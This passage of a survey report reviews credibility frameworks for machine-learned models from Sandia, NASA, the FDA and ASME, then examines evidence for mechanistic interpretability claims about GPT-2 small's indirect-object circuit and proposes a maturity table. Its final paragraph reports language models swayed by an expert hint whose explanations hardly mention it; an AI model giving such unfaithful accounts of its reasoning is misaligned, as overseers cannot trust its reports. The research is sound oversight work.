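Jakeman and colleagues published a broader set of proposals in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*, in a study that GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) announced. They make 16 recommendations in four groups:

- **Problem definition:** state what is already known and what the model is for; specify the domains for verification, calibration, validation and application; choose the quantities of interest with care; and document the model's structure.
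- **Verification:** test the code on idealised problems and the accuracy of the solution on realistic benchmarks.
- **Validation:** calibrate probabilistically, validate against requirements specific to the purpose, and quantify the uncertainty of predictions.
- **Continuous credibility building:** among other things, document the data, their effect on the model and how people processed them.

This list keeps both kinds of verification, unlike the Sandia News list. The idealised problems serve the same purpose as exact solutions, much as the artificial data did for the epidemic model, and the benchmarks show whether training still works on something closer to the real task.

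Naming four separate domains is especially helpful for learned models. The NACA 0012 surrogate's training data covered angles of attack from −10° to 10°, but Kirsch and colleagues compared its predictions with measurements only from −4° to 10°. A prediction at −8° is therefore inside the calibration domain but outside the validation domain. Because the airfoil is symmetric, an easy check is to compare the predictions at −8° and 8°, which should have exactly opposite lift and the same drag. This check would also be good evidence for Sandia's domain awareness row.

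Probabilistic calibration means finding a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. This is manageable for the five constants in the plate's failure formula but much harder for a network with thousands of weights. Validating a model against its purpose makes adequacy part of validation, although Oberkampf and colleagues had tried to keep the two separate. Combining them doesn't distort a score here, because the recommendations are not levels.

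### NASA's advice on AI models

In section 4.5.3 of its 2026 handbook, NASA recommends treating an AI model that predicts the behaviour of a real system much like any other model. Chatbots and note-taking tools mostly fall outside the standard, although NASA makes an exception for notes whose accuracy is critical, such as those taken during validation tests. A surrogate model has all the assumptions and limits of the simulation it approximates, and adds its own.

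NASA considers the curation of training data perhaps the most important evidence about an AI model. It suggests that analysts show, where applicable:

- that they have enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs
- that the data cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- that they have looked for coincidental patterns
- that the data are not "too clean" to prepare the model for noisy inputs

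The first item is difficult to apply to neural networks. The wing-section network had layers of 28, 128 and 256 units, or about 37,000 parameters. If the five test points in each run were a tenth of the data, it learned from about 45 simulations. That is far too few for so many parameters by traditional standards, yet the network predicted well between its training points. NASA warns that an oversized network may pick up coincidental patterns, and Kirsch and colleagues admit that theirs was "somewhat large". An assessor would have to decide whether good results on held-out data make up for the shortage of training data.

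### The FDA's draft for drugs

The FDA's 2023 guidance on device simulations excluded stand-alone machine learning. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, but not AI used in drug discovery. As in V&V 40, the company first defines the question and the context of use and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

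The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

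The FDA wants training data to be "fit for use", meaning relevant and reliable. It also wants companies to describe the data that trained the model separately from the data they used to choose between versions of it. Many machine learning practitioners call the second kind "validation" data. The FDA sensibly avoids that word here, because it could lead an engineer to mistake choosing a model for testing it.

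The draft also addresses what the FDA calls data drift, where a model's performance can change because new inputs differ from its training data. This concern matters less for a physics code, but companies may have to keep checking a machine-learned model after they start using it.

The FDA does not appear to have finalized the document, which a federal guidance portal still listed as a draft in July 2026. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Under an executive order, the agency now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI (FDA, 2026), so a search for a final version may need to include that term.

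### ASME's committee and its axioms

ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee works on the credibility of machine learning. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed a framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (Kaizer, 2025) and named four difficulties:

- A framework broad enough for every learned model may be of little use for any particular one.
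- Engineers have fitted models to data for over a century, so it is unclear why machine learning should pose special problems.
- Frameworks for physics-based models already exist, and learned models may not need a separate one.
- Existing frameworks depend on experience and expert judgement, so they may miss kinds of error that nobody has met before.

Kaizer addresses the first difficulty by limiting the framework to models that predict physical values, which narrows its scope. For the second and third, Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which people know more than the current data show, so one framework could serve both. Sandia took nearly the opposite approach, starting with a table for physics-based models and replacing most of the rows.

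For the fourth, Kaizer starts from axioms that must hold for any credible model and asks whether a team can reasonably demonstrate each one. This should make missing arguments easier to notice, but it still takes expert judgement to choose the axioms and decide what counts as a reasonable demonstration.

### What the assessor still has to decide

Sandia, NASA, the FDA and Jakeman and colleagues all judge credibility for a stated use and want a record of where the training data came from. None gives a general figure for how much data is enough. They are probably right not to, since 45 simulations may be enough for two smooth curves but far too few for predicting rare side effects. Without such a figure, though, two assessors can look at the same dataset and disagree about whether it is representative.

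Assessors also have to judge how long their evidence stays valid. Kirsch and colleagues could measure the effect of retraining because their network trained in seconds. If a network takes weeks to train, a team may have only one version of it and not know how much a retrained one would differ. A PCMM assessment describes the work as of one date, and Sandia's adapted table has no row for later changes to the model.

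There is less agreement on explanations. Sandia gives them a separate row, while the FDA mainly asks companies to be open about how they built their models. NASA compares AI models to commercial simulation tools whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. It also notes in its handbook that even "open" AI models often have public weights but secret training data, which may make them difficult or impossible to evaluate. Under NASA's standard, such a model would presumably score 0 for data pedigree even if it predicted well.

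## What experiments on neural networks show about evidence for mechanistic claims

Sandia's table for machine-learned models calls for a team to assess its explanations but gives no method for doing so. Interpretability researchers have spent several years testing their own explanations, often on the same few examples. The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

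### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because it uses a stricter scoring rule, such as requiring the right name to score higher than every other word.

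The explanation involves 26 heads of seven kinds. Three kinds do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect that John appears twice and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads away from John.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads together give the model a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when the ordinary name movers are missing.

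To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. However, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, so the cruder explanation scores better if faithfulness is the only criterion.

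The backup heads are one reason that faithfulness is not enough. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so anyone judging importance by ablation would have concluded that these heads hardly matter. They therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking that performance fell equally in both. With random sets of heads, or whole kinds of heads, the full circuit did well and the cut-down one did worse. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and on these sets the two circuits did about equally badly.

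The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that appears only once, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This is some of the best evidence for the explanation, because the prediction could easily have failed. But it supports the general idea that the model detects repeated names more than it supports this particular circuit of 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the examples without the circuit.

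The circuit also depends on MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which nobody explained. These layers sit between GPT-2 small's attention layers and process each word position separately. The tests left all of them in place. When the researchers removed all but the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices a researcher must make, including the size of the parts, the replacement value, and whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

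| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activity with that from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the opposite order |
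| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Miller and colleagues think that ablating connections at specific word positions best represents the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of such connections. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. A score that high is also a failure to reproduce the model, though readers who assume higher is better might miss it.

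The result in the last row of the table depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.0 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 89%. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%.

Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

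Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. When the full model's scores for the two answers are nearly equal, the circuit's score is divided by a number close to zero. If the model's difference on the second sentence above were 0.005, the circuit's 1.0 would count as 20,000%. Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model before dividing, and found that it tended to be smaller on the prompts with the worst scores. They tested three tasks, including indirect objects, in two small models. This explains the outliers well, but it is less convincing for the wide middle of the range, since half of all sentences are unlikely to have a denominator near zero.

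Better measurement will not resolve some of the disagreement between tests. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network that other researchers had built directly from a short program, so its mechanism was known. One connection carries only the position of each word, which is the same for every input. Ablating the connection by setting its activity to zero removes this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Substituting activity from another input preserves the information, so the connection counts as unnecessary. Both results are correct because the two ablations test different things. Engineers can refine a mesh to get closer to the exact solution of the equations, but researchers have no perfect ablation to approach in the same way. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the claim specifies which ablation was used.

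### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the question "how high is the score?" with statistical tests that a circuit can fail. They set three demanding ones:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score should be unrelated to the full model's.
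- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that somebody added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks built from programs. The other four each perform one task: completing a repeated sequence (induction), filling in a function's documentation (docstring), identifying the indirect object of a sentence, or choosing a year later than a given one (greater-than).

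| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The only two circuits from GPT-2 small, the most realistic network, were also the only two that failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models.

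Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in their indirect-object circuit contributed at least 1% of the logit difference, though they often had to remove other heads before a head's contribution became visible. The two results are compatible, because a head can be useful even if some of its connections are not.

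A circuit that fails these tests can still have value. Both GPT-2 small circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, a result that would be very unlikely if the researchers had picked heads by chance.

The equivalence test is also a poor guide to the size of an error. It counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, so a circuit that is always slightly worse will fail, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a clear fault, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real fault.

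They also found that ablating either of the GPT-2 small circuits, by substituting activity from a similar sentence, did more damage than ablating the entire model in the same way. Damage from ablation alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody has found the right parts.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if a circuit passes every test of faithfulness, other circuits could pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as by computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

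The researchers first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. To test a part, they copied its activity from one input into a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

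As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation can fail in few cases. A language model handles far more inputs, which might rule out most competing explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once give this some support, since they had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks this problem of multiple explanations disappears in large models should show why, which seems fair.

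Any of the 45,500 explanations will do for predicting the network's answers on familiar inputs. But a researcher who wants to edit or delete a mechanism needs to know where it is, and the explanations place it in different parts of the network. Corona and Orient had a similar problem with their plate, because several plausible fits to the same data gave different threshold velocities.

### New samples and new settings

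Automatic methods now find most circuits by scoring every connection and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Ablating each connection in turn is slow, so popular methods estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines how much the resulting circuits change when the researcher changes something that should matter little.

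The experiments used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. The main experiment drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole method on each. It then compared the resulting circuits by overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
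|---|---|---|
| Random redraw of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 14. Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.8, or about 18 shared connections, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Surprisingly, paraphrasing a prompt disturbs a circuit less than redrawing the same prompts does. This may be partly because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject-verb agreement task, so the averages cover different tasks. The comparison between paraphrasing and redrawing is therefore less reliable than the finding that redrawing changes the circuit a lot.

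Changing the method's settings had larger effects. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, overlap fell as low as 0.071, where circuits of six and nine connections shared only one. But these circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is no reason to expect two bad explanations to match. The greater-than task gives stronger evidence, because a circuit with 10 connections and one with 28 shared only three, although each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Either circuit would look equally good in a paper that reported only one circuit and its error.

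Some of this instability comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's importance still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. The gradient-based estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

Better estimates can therefore help. The leading method moves the input in small steps from a corrupted prompt to the real one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in a connection's activity. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step and add the results. Suppose there are two steps with gradients of 5 and 1, and the activity changes by 0 in the first and by 1 in the second. The older method gives 1 × (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3, although the activity wasn't changing when the gradient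 was large. The new one gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. In tests on four models, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the older method, and often more.

Wu and colleagues identified the circuit for each prompt separately in GPT-2 small's subject-verb task. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Circuits in the indirect-object task also depended on the template. This seems to contradict the 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but a circuit averaged over many templates could be stable even if the model uses a different circuit for each one.

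If they are right, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found with 15 templates may be a blend of several circuits, and a sixteenth template might need yet another. Wu and colleagues took a circuit from one sentence and used it to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there are endless ways to phrase the task. Researchers can still make claims limited to named templates, which are easier to defend.

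They also tested training models with very few nonzero connections as a possible remedy. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify part of a network before they interpret it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified version still matches the network on inputs unlike those used to make it.

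Researchers trained small two-layer models to close brackets correctly, using sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. An attention head weights positions in a sequence by comparing lists of numbers, and the researchers simplified the models by cutting these lists from 32 numbers to as few as four. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often made different predictions, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

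Another simplification had the opposite fault. The researchers restricted the attention head to the bracket it weighted most heavily. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. So a simplified version can match the original on several tests with unfamiliar inputs and still differ from it on another.

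The gaps were smaller in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The largest gap was for a head that helps to repeat a word from earlier in the code. With this head simplified, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java showed no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

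These again correspond to validation and application domains, and the extrapolation from one to the other is just as easy to overlook. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when fitting the simplification might narrow the gap, but a feature that matters only on rare inputs could still be too weak for the simplification to keep.

Stand-ins for larger models leave out more. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced a language model's MLP layers with components whose units are easier to label. The replacement model gave the same next word as the original in about half of cases. Adding correction terms could make the two agree exactly on any one prompt. This helps in studying that prompt, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that the explanation is right.

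### Benchmarks for methods

A method is easier to trust if it has found the right answer in cases where the answer was already known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small networks to test methods this way, including one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assigned each step of a known program to a part of each network. During training, they copied a part's activity from one input into a run on another, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would. They also did this with parts that had no assigned step, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the intended circuit affected the output.

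They tested five discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time, did best, but its lead over the best gradient-based method was not statistically significant. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which heads and layers to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had shown no clear winner.

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large ones. Their own results cast some doubt on this. The simplest gradient-based method did badly, possibly because the unusual training had left the networks with very small gradients, a problem that an ordinary network might not have. The benchmark's ground truth is also imperfect, since setting activity to zero showed effects from parts that were supposed to have none.

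*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on five language models whose mechanisms nobody knows for certain. One track of the benchmark covers circuits, and the other covers methods that look for a particular variable, such as a name's position, in the network's activity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, says that the circuit track scores faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. This avoids rewarding a lucky choice of size, but the score still depends on the ablation. Competitors improved their results by combining several methods and by dropping connections whose effects were unstable, which fits the evidence that single runs are unreliable.

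The best entries in the variable track used more flexible, nonlinear methods. More flexibility also makes it easier to find a match that the network doesn't use, as with the 159 matches in the XOR network, so a higher score in this track warrants some caution.

Using MIB, Mueller and colleagues also found that the units of sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons for locating variables. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activity in terms of many more units, few of them active at once. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If neurons are good enough, researchers can skip that layer of approximation, though they would still have to show how the neurons work together.

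AI agents now do some of the interpreting, so benchmarks based on famous circuits also risk testing whether an agent can recall a circuit rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main heads of the indirect-object circuit and refers to published work on it, wrongly crediting that work to Anthropic. A network with a new, unpublished mechanism would be a fairer test.

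### Proofs from mechanisms

All these experiments check a sample of inputs or ablations, and a fault may lie outside the sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) instead uses explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The networks had one attention layer and picked the largest number from a list.

One could test a network this simple on every possible list, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already give 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million lists, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. If the network attends to the largest number and copies it, a program can calculate the most that smaller numbers could interfere, and so check huge groups of lists at once.

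The proof is valid even if the explanation is poor, because the program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation gives a weak result, such as a guarantee of 20% accuracy for a network that is nearly always right. Gross and colleagues therefore propose grading an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers that use the method, adds that the length of the proof measures how simple the explanation is. The resulting grade has a clear meaning, unlike most of the scores above.

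These proofs are hard to scale because real networks never match an explanation exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof can exploit. The proof has to assume the worst case for every difference, and the effects of these assumptions accumulate through the network. Even in their toy networks, Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the attention heads copy. They had not tried networks with MLPs, which GPT-2 small has in all 12 layers. They suggest proving guarantees about typical cases instead, which might work for larger networks but would no longer rule out a rare failure.

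## A maturity table for mechanistic interpretability claims

The tests of the indirect-object circuit gave mixed results, so anyone who wants to rely on the circuit has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient for their purpose. In 2026 several groups published checklists for mechanistic interpretability claims, but none specifies how much evidence a particular use requires.

### Published checklists

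Many findings about a network can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and one neuron is active whenever the model picks the masculine form. If every doctor in the test texts is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may be responding to doctors or to men, and only texts that include one without the other can show which. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. These criteria are sound, but they don't specify what a researcher should record.

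*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is more specific and sorts evidence into three rungs. A classifier that detects a concept in a network's activity shows an association. An ablation shows the effect of an intervention. A counterfactual claim, on the top rung, is about what the model would have done with a particular text if part of the model had behaved differently. Under the paper's seven-item checklist, researchers state the quantity measured, the rung their method reaches and the rung their claim needs, and they weaken the claim if it needs a higher rung than the method reaches. The other items cover alternatives not ruled out, robustness checks and the conditions under which the claim applies.

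Joshi and colleagues also had a language model rate 186 claims from 50 papers, and it judged 53% of the claims to be worded more strongly than the method allowed. That figure is uncertain, because when seven models rated the same claims under fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The instructions also put the word "encodes" on the top rung, while an example in the checklist puts it on the bottom one, so an author could follow the checklist and still be rated as overclaiming.

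Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask for the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal conclusion. A paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if they fail. For the indirect-object circuit they list three assumptions:

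- the circuit contains every pathway that does the task
- ablation does not wake up parallel pathways
- the logit difference captures the behaviour

The list is useful because the second assumption is false, as the backup name movers show.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of ten papers. They report the same result for another 30, but their coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26). A checklist item that careful readers interpret differently should be reworded before anyone uses it to grade papers.

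The case for outside checking is stronger. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications and criticisms that would not fill a paper. They also built a small tool that uses a language model to check an explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit met eight and failed two, because it said nothing about repeated runs with different random seeds or about ties when removing connections. The tool checks whether the text presents evidence, so a confident paragraph can pass even if the experiments don't support it. For example, the toy explanation met the guideline on necessity, although the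 published circuit contains many connections that Shi and colleagues could remove with little effect.

The fullest set of measurements comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They propose five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** do the importance scores match the measured effects of interventions?
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for?
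- **Stability:** do the findings survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases?
- **Causal validity:** are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- **Human interpretability:** does the explanation help people predict or repair the model?

Each dimension comes with formulas. Two of those for causal validity are:

necessity = 1 − (score with the parts ablated ÷ full model's score)

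sufficiency = score with everything else ablated ÷ full model's score

The indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of (3.56 − 0.46) ÷ 3.56 = 0.87. But the name movers get a necessity of only 0.05, because backup heads compensate when they are removed. Someone who applied the formula literally would drop the name movers from the explanation. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics could be reasonable, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions takes substantial resources.

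Some neighbouring fields already use levels. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) sets levels for brain-imaging studies, each of which limits what a researcher may claim. A first result on held-out data counts only as an "exploratory signal", and researchers may not call a finding mechanistic without causal evidence or evidence that the measurement captures the intended concept. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades AI agents from 0 to 7 and treats a level as a lower bound given the evidence examined. The nearest scale for explanations of neural networks is by Goode and colleagues at Sandia. It has no row for testing the method or the stability of its results.

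### Before anyone scores

The preconditions, table, cap and scores below are a new proposal that nobody has tried on a project. The four levels and the separate required levels come from the PCMM, and the idea of preconditions comes from Hills and colleagues. The choice of rows, the descriptors, the review rule and the stricter cap are new, though several descriptors draw on the checklists above.

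An assessor should refuse to score a claim until the team has written down four things. For the indirect-object circuit, they might read:

- **Exact claim:** in GPT-2 small, 26 named heads detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name to the output. With every other head replaced by its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, they keep at least 80% of the average logit difference.
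- **Intended use:** choosing which follow-up experiments to run.
- **Input distribution:** sentences built from the 15 published templates.
- **Measured behaviour:** the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

The 80% is invented, but without a number the claim cannot fail. The claim also has to name the ablation, because different ablations test different things. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a network wired like a fly's visual system, similarly found that its circuits varied with how the researcher described them and which trained copy of the network was studied. A claim should therefore state the model family, the trained copy, the intervention and the kind of circuit.

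Writing the claim down also settles early whether it is about whole attention heads or the connections between them, which Wang and colleagues left for later researchers to decide.

### The table

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the computation | Nobody has measured what the explanation leaves out | Measured, but important parts remain unexplained | All important kinds of part explained; remainder measured | Everything explained that changes the behaviour by more than a stated tolerance |
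| Specificity of the algorithm | A label or a location, such as "layer 9 handles names" | A role in words for each part | Ordered steps, assigned to parts, that predict the direction of changes | A program or formula that predicts the size of changes |
| Method check | Method never tried on a network with a known mechanism, or it failed | Found the main parts of a known mechanism in a toy network | Rates of missed and wrongly included parts known for several suitable networks | The same for networks resembling the target, with the answer hidden from the analysts |
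| Estimation error | One sample, one seed and one ablation | Some of these varied; size of the spread roughly known, even if large | All varied where they apply; the claim survives every reasonable choice | Small, measured spread for every part of the claim across the input distribution |
| Validation | Tested only on the inputs used to find the mechanism | New inputs or interventions, without predictions and pass marks fixed in advance | Predicted interventions on held-out inputs, with pass marks fixed in advance and every result reported | The same for every step of the mechanism, including several interventions at once |
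| Uncertainty and rival explanations | None considered | Rivals named, and some simple controls run | Claim beats matched controls and at least one serious rival; surviving rivals listed | Systematic search for rivals; every survivor leads to the same decision |
| Domain coverage | Nobody has compared the tested inputs with those in the intended use | Tests cover a small or unknown share of the intended inputs | Tests cover the main kinds of input; somebody has searched for counterexamples and reported them | Wide, independent search finds no failure that matters, or a proof bounds the failures |
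| Review required for any row | None | A colleague who did not do the analysis checks the code and data | People outside the team rerun the main tests | People outside the organisation, with no stake in the result, design and run their own tests |

A claim reaches a level only if the team has done all the work for that level and every level below it. Scores are whole numbers. An assessor who gives a 0 should add "not attempted" if nobody has done the work, because users of the PCMM complained that a 0 could mean either weak work or no work.

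The validation row depends on researchers writing down their predictions before they see the results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability (2026)*, a study of why language models write the wrong sign in mathematics, shows that this is practical. The researchers stored a dated document with six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each before computing any result on held-out data for a model. They tested each prediction against its mark once and reported the misses.

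In engineering, a plate simulation with a 10% error may still be useful, but if an attention head does not do what an interpretability claim says, the claim is false as written. The team then has to revise the claim and test the new version on fresh inputs, or the team will be fitting the claim to the test.

The choice of control matters a great deal when testing rival explanations. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. The hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, although their later explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the models' activity that carried the hint into the explanation. In the most promising case, altering the direction had a clear effect, much larger than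 that of altering a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. At most 39% of the effect therefore depended on what the hint said, which the random control alone would not have revealed.

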